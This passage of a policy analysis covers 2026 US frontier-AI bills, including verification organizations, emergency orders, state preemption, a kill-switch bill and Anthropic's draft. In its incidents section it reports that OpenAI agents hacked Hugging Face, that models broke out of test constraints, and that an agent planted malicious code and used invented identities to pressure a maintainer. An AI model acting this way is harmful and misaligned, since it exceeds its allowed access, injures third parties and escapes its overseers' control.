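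ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies would make this comparison themselves when deciding whether to release a risky model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. He is right that companies would make the initial decision. An IVO would review the largest companies' judgment, but the bill does not require the IVO's approval before a release, and smaller developers would have no IVO.

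### Frameworks, audits and reports

A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework much like the one the state laws require. The main addition is that the new Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, but a federal regulator with the power to set minimum requirements would have one.

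The yearly compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, including the 30-day deadline for publishing the results. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no federal license.

All frontier developers, including Alder, would have to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report would have to include the results of risk assessments under the developer's framework. Alder would not be required to write a framework, so it might have few results to report.

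A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers is much the same as in the state laws. Loss of control and unauthorized access to a model's weights both count as critical safety incidents even if nobody gets hurt, so the bill avoids the limit that kept California's law from covering the OpenAI hack. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a company could argue that a model which briefly left its test environment was never out of control.

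Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department and disclose their owners. They would have to send the department regular summaries of risk from internal use, which the states also require. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue over violations, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take priority. Trahan's office had defended this arrangement in June as a way to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

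### Independent verification organizations

The IVO model is based on the idea that private specialists can keep up with AI better than a government agency can. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed and championed it, wants verifiers to compete under government supervision. Congress would set acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as the goal, and each IVO would propose its own way to test for it.

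To get a license, an organization would submit a plan that describes its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a license if, for example, the IVO's methods became obsolete or models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation. In the second case, the IVO could keep its license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

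A very large developer would hire an IVO for continuous assessment and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften the findings first. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days.

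If the IVO decides that a model lacks acceptable mitigation and poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The June draft allowed seven days and sent such cases to the Attorney General, whose only option would have been to go to court.

The July bill does not clearly settle what happens when a developer's mitigation is inadequate but the danger is not imminent, a problem Bullock had raised about the June draft. A developer can be penalized for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not answering its report, but no clause plainly penalizes a developer for answering that it will ignore the recommendations. The Under Secretary might be able to close the gap by regulation, because the rules must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", but a court could read that phrase as applying only to the IVOs. In the meantime,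 pressure on developers would come mainly from the published report.

The IVOs' own incentives are also uncertain. Bullock warned that when companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors compete to cause the least trouble, and that under Illinois's law only the prospect of later lawsuits discourages this. The July bill would largely remove that prospect for IVOs by making them immune from lawsuits over catastrophic losses unless the plaintiff proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but under this bill that would mean losing a license rather than paying damages. Firms may not enter the market without immunity, since no small firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But with immunity, accountability would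 depend heavily on a regulator willing to revoke licenses.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

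The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The government would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order, although the hearing officer would work for the Secretary who issued it.

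A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal. In the slowest case, the developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The final order could then run until day 135 without renewal. The Secretary must lift an order early if the danger has passed or the developer has met the order's conditions.

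Under the bill, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final order replaced it, so a developer could lose the use of its main product for up to 45 days without a judge examining the evidence. Once the final order was issued, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

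These procedures look less harsh compared with what the government did in June without them. According to Bullock, on 12 June the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock called the authority legally questionable and noted that Anthropic had no due process. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to block any other action taken substantially for that reason. An administration might still give a different reason, such as ordinary export policy, and the courts would have to decide whether it was the real one.

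The trigger is loosely worded. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. That chance can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A cautious Secretary would probably read "imminent" in its everyday sense, but the definition does not clearly require that reading.

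### What violations would cost

Most violations of the reporting and verification duties carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that files a required incident report 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million. Violating an emergency order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, or up to $300 million for 30 days. These are the maximums for a single continuing violation. A court could impose less, and a company with several violations could owe more.

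The effect depends heavily on the company. For Alder, $30 million is three quarters of its revenue over three years. Cedar earns about $556 million in an average month, so the $300 million penalty would take a little over half of what it earned while it defied the order. A company of Cedar's size might accept the penalty to keep a valuable model running. But anyone who willfully violates an emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years, and executives are likely to take that more seriously.

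IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the daily penalties in the June draft go far beyond the capped fines in the state laws. The July bill keeps the daily penalties and applies them to frontier developers of every size, while the states' fines for these duties apply only to large developers. The penalty for failing to register would be much lower, at $10,000 a day.

### The ban on new state duties

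Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. California's training data law, which the June draft would have displaced, would probably survive because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

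According to the summary from Representative Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as the frontier statutes in California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" makes this less certain, because a state could argue that a law already in force imposes no new obligations, and a court would give the statutory text more weight than a sponsor's summary. But the ban applies to enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing laws.

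The incident reporting clause is broader than its sponsors described. It covers all "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophic ones. If a state required the developer of a medical model to report errors that injured patients, the July bill could block that requirement even though no federal duty would replace it. Carson of ARI warned of this danger to laws that protect patients and consumers, and blamed the drafting rather than the sponsors' intentions.

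The timing would create another gap, because Section 9 would take effect on enactment. The Commerce Department would then have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish federal frameworks. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with room for clients, so that requirement could start much later. California's law is already in force, so Californians could lose its protections months or years before the federal ones began.

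The bill also does not make the ban on state rules depend on the federal duties surviving in court. If judges struck down the disclosure rules on First Amendment grounds, the ban might remain. The ban has no expiry date. In June, Trahan's office had defended the three-year limit as "forcing Congress to remain engaged", and that argument counts against the July version. The June limit also had a drawback, because most of the federal duties would have lapsed on the same day as the ban.

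The sponsors defended preemption as necessary for clear rules. Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", and Peters contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". In a joint article that DLA Piper quotes, Obernolte and Trahan had also argued that people's protection from AI should not depend on their zip code. That is a good reason to set a national minimum, but not to stop states from exceeding it.

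### Whistleblowers and the missing office

The June draft would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. An employer that retaliated would have owed double back pay, and no employment contract could have waived the protection. Bullock still considered the section seriously defective because it did not protect someone who reported a grave danger that broke no law. Trahan's office had signaled that it might fix the problem, but the July bill contains no whistleblower section.

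The bill let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, so ARI slightly overstated the problem when it said that whistleblowers had no avenue for reporting a violation. But the bill did not protect employees from being fired for making such a report, and few people will report an incident if they may lose their job for it.

None of the six sponsors' statements at the introduction mentioned the omission. Obernolte has a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce in May 2025 and had not moved since, according to wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The sponsors may have left the protection out of the July bill to avoid sending the bill to a third committee, but that would leave the protection dependent on a stalled bill.

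The new regulator is just as incomplete. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the IVOs, receive the reports and review the thresholds, but the bill creates the position in a single definition. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official without Senate confirmation. The bill does not set up a staff, authorize money or allow the higher salaries that the June draft offered technical experts. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registration. Without subpoena power, the official would depend largely on what developers, auditors and IVOs handed over. The sponsors' summary describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow" and does not address the budget.

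The bill would also depend on officials being willing to use its powers. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Under the July bill, Lutnick would choose the Under Secretary and decide on emergency orders. Bullock said of the June draft that it could still be worth putting the legal powers in place for a time when officials wanted to use them.

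The July bill does not mention CAISI, which the June draft had made the regulator. Obernolte was already trying to write CAISI into law through a separate bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June, four weeks before the July bill appeared. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, members adopted an amendment by Foushee, who had helped reject the Great American AI Act earlier that month. A testing office evidently had support from both parties as long as the bill did not include preemption. If both bills became law, the Commerce Department would have CAISI to test models and an Under Secretary to regulate their developers, but the July bill does not say how the two would work together.

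### The supporters' case

Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The narrower preemption removed much of the earlier objection, and the emergency orders would give the federal government a power that no state had. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, valued the bill's flexibility, since it would license organizations to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate instead of writing technical standards into the statute.

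Others stressed what the government would learn. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought that federal third-party evaluation would quickly build expertise and give officials insight into the models that companies use internally. This is probably the best argument for passing an imperfect bill, because regulators cannot develop that expertise during an emergency and the states are unlikely to develop it at all.

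The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan collected many of these endorsements, so they are not a balanced sample of opinion. Even so, several include the critics' reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Encode AI's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the bill was meaningfully better than the June draft but that important issues remained. Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, called it "not perfect" and only a first step.

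By late July, the supporters and ARI agreed on more than their headlines suggested. Both wanted independent review and federal enforcement, and both saw a problem with displacing state rules too early. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Obernolte and Trahan both sit, and to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no further action.

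## Incidents, blocked Senate bills and an industry draft, July to October 2026

On 23 July 2026, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the July bill, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down a dangerous model. Lieu's commission had rejected the June draft, and Moran is a Texas Republican. AI agents belonging to OpenAI had recently hacked another company. By the end of September, that incident and others like it had led more members of Congress to want federal officials to examine the models directly, or to be able to stop them. The state laws, by contrast, rely mostly on documents that developers write about themselves.

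### The OpenAI hack and the kill switch bill

The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026), the company alerted the FBI after detecting an intruder that stole data over several days. The intruder was a group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as web access. Independent researchers found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part. OpenAI said they had acted in "unexpected" ways. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and 14 other attorneys general joined him in asking it to preserve its records.

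In early August, Alspach (2026) noted in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed models breaking out of their constraints during hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had just reported an incident of its own, in which an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. By late September, people were publicly debating who is legally accountable when an AI agent does the hacking, as PBS News described in *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

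These incidents happened while companies and officials were still testing the models. Several of the bills that members promoted in response would not cover a model that escapes during a test, because the legal duties they impose begin only when a company releases the model.

The kill switch bill does not depend on release in the same way. It would require developers of powerful frontier models to include a switch that lets a human turn the model off, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). It would also give the Department of Homeland Security new power to order shutdowns, Roll Call reported. The government could restrict a risky model instead of shutting it down, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

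A shutdown switch helps only once someone knows which model to turn off. The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems for days, and the company could not have asked anyone to stop them until it knew whose they were. A developer's switch also cannot stop a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. The power to order a shutdown is probably the more important half of the bill, but it overlaps with the emergency orders in the July bill, which would reserve that power for the Secretary of Commerce. To pass both bills sensibly, Congress would have to decide which department was in charge.

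In mid-September, Lieu was still urging colleagues to support the bill. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the election recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before it left for six weeks.

### Two proposals older than the hack

Moran had introduced a narrower House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June. Its subject overlaps with several Senate proposals. Developers would have to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents within seven days of discovering them, and in the most serious cases the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours. The reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights, threats involving biological or nuclear weapons, and attempts by a model to evade human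 oversight or get around its safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story.

That last category is the most useful, because it covers attempts. California counts a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or gets hurt, which is why its law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Moran's deadline is longer than the 72 hours in the July bill, but his is the only one of these bills that would require the department to pass urgent reports on to Congress quickly. He thought a separate reporting bill could win support from both parties sooner than a large package. That is plausible, since the bill would cost companies little and create no new regulator. Neither chamber had passed it by the time Congress left for the election.

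Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Senate's oldest proposal of this kind, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 29 September 2025. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would require the Energy Department to run a program that tests advanced AI systems and collects data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. Developers could not deploy a system until they had met the program's criteria, according to PYMNTS (2025). That is close to licensing, which the administration rejects and none of the three state laws requires.

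The hack gave Hawley and Blumenthal another argument for an existing bill. In September 2026 they asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do to computer systems and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported. Hawley described the aim more modestly to Roll Call, saying he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it". A ban on deployment goes much further than that, so he may have been trying to reassure Republican colleagues. The leaders did not schedule a vote.

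### Warner's two bills

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, put forward two testing bills within ten weeks. The bills have similar names and each would create a new board, so they are easy to mistake for a single bill.

Sen. Mark Warner announced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act on 21 July as part of a wider agenda that also dealt with AI infrastructure, competition and workers, according to his office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model by its abilities, as one that performs at a high level, or could be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover a dangerous model that a company had trained cheaply,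 which a threshold based on computing power would miss. But a developer might not know in advance whether the law applied to its model.

An AI Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, would work out how to test for those abilities. NIST, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency and the Commerce Secretary would each choose members. The Secretary would also have to appoint outside experts, including some who work with AI developers. Members could not vote on matters that would directly benefit their employers.

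Under the bill, the NSA would test frontier models before release. A developer would have to give the agency's AI Security Center access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. Companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could also test how the model might affect their own systems before its public release. The NSA would then send the developer voluntary guidance on security threats. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) accurately described the government testing as mandatory, but a developer could still release a model after a bad result.

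A developer that skipped the testing would get seven days' notice to withdraw the model and hand it over. If it refused, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. Cedar, the invented company from the previous section with $20 billion in revenue over three years, takes in $100,000 about every eight minutes. But the bill sets $100,000 as a minimum, so a court could impose a much larger fine.

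Incident reporting would be voluntary. Companies, public bodies and researchers could report incidents to NIST, which would publish an anonymized database of them. Hugging Face could have reported the hack under this system, but not under a law that only covers reports from developers. OpenAI would not have been required to report anything.

Warner brought the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act to the Senate floor on 29 September, with support from fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. This is a different bill from the one he announced in July. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) gives its name, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions.

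| | Secure AI Development Act | AI Risk Management and Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Presented on the Senate floor | 21 July 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| New body | AI Risk Board, within NIST | AI Safety Board, within the Commerce Department |
| What the body does | Designs tests and recommends practices | Sets enforceable technical standards and security controls |
| Access before release | 21 days, for the NSA | 45 days, for the board |
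| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |

The September bill would also require developers to have safety plans. Neither bill is a version of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would put testing in the Energy Department, or of Moran's, which would not require testing.

The longer access period would give the government more than twice as long to find problems. To release a model on 1 December, a developer would have to give the NSA access by 10 November under the earlier bill, or the board access by 17 October under the later one. The longer wait would affect companies' release schedules, which matter to those competing to release models a few weeks before their rivals.

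Moving the work from the NSA to a board in the Commerce Department may also have made the proposal easier for the public to follow. Trahan made a similar argument for her own bill at a Washington event in September, Roll Call reported. She said it would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" instead of inside the national security apparatus. But the NSA already employs people who can judge a model's hacking ability, while a new board would have to recruit its own.

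In ten weeks, Warner moved from voluntary incident reports and optional guidance to mandatory reports and enforceable standards. The incidents are the obvious explanation, and Schatz cited them directly, telling Grube (2026) in an interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that agents were already escaping and doing real harm. But it is hard to tell how much the hacks would have changed by themselves, because other pressures were building too. In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten human existence, and an election was approaching.

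Both of Warner's bills would give officials access before release, so neither would clearly have put them inside OpenAI while its agents were escaping from a test. The safety plans and standards in the September bill might cover that problem, depending on what the board wrote.

### Why the bipartisan talks stalled

Meanwhile, Senate Republicans and Democrats were negotiating a bill with a better chance of passing. Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was working on it with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune and Klobuchar had worked together on an AI accountability bill that a committee approved in the previous Congress.

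The three senators published no text. Most of what is known about their draft comes from Senate aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The draft would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

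A company can comply with the state laws by following its plan, even if the plan is weak, but a duty of care would require it to take reasonable steps whatever the plan contained. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable for a technology this new, so a court or an agency would have to decide case by case.

The talks seemed close to success for a few days in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported on 14 September that the talks could advance that week and that OpenAI remained their strongest supporter. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both said that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety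 talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was "frustrated" that there was still no bipartisan agreement.

The main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test the models, while Cruz wanted to limit the Commerce Department's authority. State law was another obstacle. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. The bill needed 60 votes, and a deal without her would have had trouble attracting enough other Democrats.

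Republican leaders were not pushing hard either. Thune told reporters on 15 September that he would see whether the bill "gets any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote. Trump had just called the danger a hoax. Cruz had also lost time by canceling a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The senators might have overcome any one of these problems, but they had only about two weeks to solve them all.

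Warnings from technology industry leaders did not break the deadlock. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described increasingly urgent warnings running into "political intransigence". Other senators tried a smaller step. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on 24 September that their measure would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. States had already created similar duties, and the measure would add a federal enforcer.

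### The coalition's three demands

Advocacy groups tried to influence the talks. On 16 September, ARI and 19 other organizations wrote to Thune, Schumer and the rest of the Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups. Five individuals also signed, including Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. The letter cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts.

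The coalition made three demands, which it called the minimum it expected from any federal framework. First, it wanted the government to set binding safety standards. Second, it wanted mandatory, independent evaluation of advanced models before companies used them internally as well as before they released them, a requirement that would come closer to addressing the OpenAI hack than either of Warner's access periods. Third, it wanted Congress to set a federal floor and let states go further. The coalition also said that whistleblower protection deserved attention.

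By that test, the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft and the July bill both failed on state law, whatever the draft ended up requiring of companies. Warner's September bill came closest, with enforceable standards and 45 days of access for a government board, but that access is not quite the independent audit the coalition wanted.

### The objection of 29 September

Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent on the day the standstill became public. The request would have bypassed committee review, debate, amendments and the 60-vote threshold. Cruz objected, and a single objection was enough to block it. The Senate took no recorded vote, so no other senator had to take a position.

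A bill can still proceed after an objection of this kind. Its sponsors can repeat the request, or introduce the bill and send it through a committee in the usual way. Warner's bill did not yet have a number. He and his colleagues are unlikely to have expected every Republican to agree to it, and senators often make such requests to force an opponent to object in public.

Cruz gave several reasons, according to Roll Call. He thought the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He said that federal standards must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He also objected to the process, saying that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner" and that a strong bill needed both parties. He added that he shared the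 concerns about safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar.

The objection to haste has some merit. A bill that creates a regulator with power over a whole industry should get a hearing, and this one had received no committee review. But Cruz chaired the committee that would normally review it, and he had canceled its markup in the summer. His objection to federal power is also narrower than it sounds, since his own talks, according to Reuters, were about a bill that would let the government block a release. The disagreement was probably over who would decide and whether states would keep their laws. By "independent judges" he may have meant courts or outside evaluators, and the difference between them is important.

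The sponsors answered that the bill was already small. Warner called it "as pared down as possible" and said that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to move. He argued that if Congress got safety wrong, it might also miss the chance to deal with AI's effects on jobs and national security. Schatz said the companies were "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" and doubted that they would regulate themselves if it would hurt their share price. Kim said the bill could be part of a more comprehensive approach.

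Schatz's argument was well timed, because AI executives signed a voluntary accord with the president at the White House the same day. But it did not address Cruz's point about state law, and neither did any of the sponsors' replies that Roll Call reported. The sponsors may have seen no need to, since people who want a floor can leave state law out of the bill.

Republicans did not all agree with Cruz about testing. In a Washington Post article that day, Hawley called for mandatory tests before release. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, preferred to let the industry propose rules first and then perhaps certify companies against them. Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November election, Belmore reported. Schatz wanted the Senate to return early if there was a catastrophe and otherwise to take up the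 issue after the election.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, while Congress was away, Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives a detailed and very critical account of the bill.

Like the July bill, the draft would have outside evaluators assess a company's models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would put the Commerce Department in charge. But the evaluators would not need a government license. They could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them. Bullock, who had worried that auditors would compete to please their clients even under the June draft, said that these evaluators would "inevitably" compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The July bill's verifiers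 would face the same pressure, but an official could revoke the license of one that did poor work.

Stopping a dangerous model would be much harder. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

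There is a reasonable case for involving a judge earlier, since the July bill would allow up to 45 days before any court examined the evidence for an emergency order. Anthropic had also seen officials act without much process in June, when the administration forced Fable 5 off the market. Hashim himself thought the draft was the work of a company that had been the target of "a capricious executive branch". But the draft goes well beyond a right to be heard. It would require the government to win a lawsuit before acting, which may be too slow in a real emergency even if the judge hurries, and its instruction to weigh harms on only one side would make winning harder.

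The draft would preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not child safety laws and some others. Hashim thought this was mostly similar to the July bill. The draft would go further than the bill by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law. Anthropic had supported the California and Illinois laws that it was now proposing to replace.

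The combination of preemption and fixed federal rules drew the sharpest criticism. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and the states would be preempted, so only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which had praised the July bill, said that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that "can evolve in time". This objection is stronger than any complaint about a particular clause, because a weak rule does less damage if a regulator can improve it. The events of September are a good reason to doubt that Congress would tighten the rules quickly.

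The draft was better than the July bill in some respects. Hashim credited it with good provisions on companies' security, and with ways of handling containment failures and the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. Containment failures had happened over the summer, so these were not minor additions. He still judged the draft much weaker overall, and he was right about licensing and the power to stop a model. But the outside commentators he quotes are all critics of the draft, so his article includes little of Anthropic's reasoning.

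Within days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. He did not say that the company would accept licensed evaluators or let the Commerce Department act before going to court.

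## Trahan's revised bill of 19 November 2026

Lori Trahan's revised bill would make it easier for officials to act against a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic's draft from a month earlier would have made it harder. The July bill would have let the Commerce Department suspend a model in an emergency but gave it no clear way to make a company fix a serious problem before it became an emergency. The revision adds a corrective order for that purpose. It also changes who chooses the outside evaluators, what companies must report, who runs the federal program and what happens to state law.

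In the release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan's office describes the document as a summary of "her updated" FRONTIER Act and promises the bill text later. Her office published the changes alone, although Jay Obernolte is the July bill's lead sponsor and Trahan is one of five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The summary does not amend H.R. 9925, which remains as Obernolte introduced it. To put the changes into legislation, a committee would have to adopt them as an amendment, or Trahan would have to introduce a new bill.

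| | July bill | Trahan revision |
|---|---|---|
| Making a developer fix a problem that is not an emergency | No clear power | Corrective order, backed by civil penalties and court orders |
| Who chooses a developer's evaluator | The developer | The government |
| Near misses | No duty to report | Developers must report them |
| Incidents the developer missed | The reporting period starts once it has reason to believe one occurred | It must also report those it should have known about |
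| Official in charge | An under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | An assistant secretary whom the Senate confirms, heading an Office of AI Security |
| State law | Ban on new state duties in three areas | Federal floor |

### The corrective order

A corrective order requires a developer to fix a specified failure to reduce risk. The July bill did not plainly penalize a developer for declining to follow an evaluator's recommendations. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* similarly complained that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on the largest.

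Suppose the evaluator for Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue over three years, finds that an employee can copy the weights of Cedar's best model without anyone else's approval. Nobody has stolen the weights and there is no sign that anyone is about to, so the danger is hardly imminent. Under the July bill, the evaluator reports the problem to Cedar and the government on the same day. Cedar has 14 days to reply, and it says that requiring a second approval would slow its engineers down. The evaluator then has seven days to say that this answer is inadequate. The formal exchange ends on day 21, and Cedar can continue to let employees copy the weights without a second approval.

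The revision would give the evaluator a duty to recommend a correction, whereas the July bill mostly assumed that it would. If Cedar refused, the government could order it to require the second approval. This order should be fairly easy to write and check, because the evaluator has already described the fault and the remedy. Useful orders are harder to write for other faults. If a model sometimes deceives its developer and nobody knows why, an official can order the company to investigate or to limit how it uses the model, but can't usefully order it to make the model honest by a certain date.

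The bill's effect depends largely on how it defines a failure to reduce risk. The July bill had evaluators test whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and that test would work badly for corrective orders. In the earlier example, a model is expected to save 100 lives and cause ten deaths, and a week of engineering work would cut the ten to five. The benefits outweigh the risk with or without the work, so a developer that skipped it would pass. If the test were instead whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions, skipping so little work would be a failure that an order could address. Keeping the July definition would therefore limit the new power mostly to models that should probably not be in use at all.

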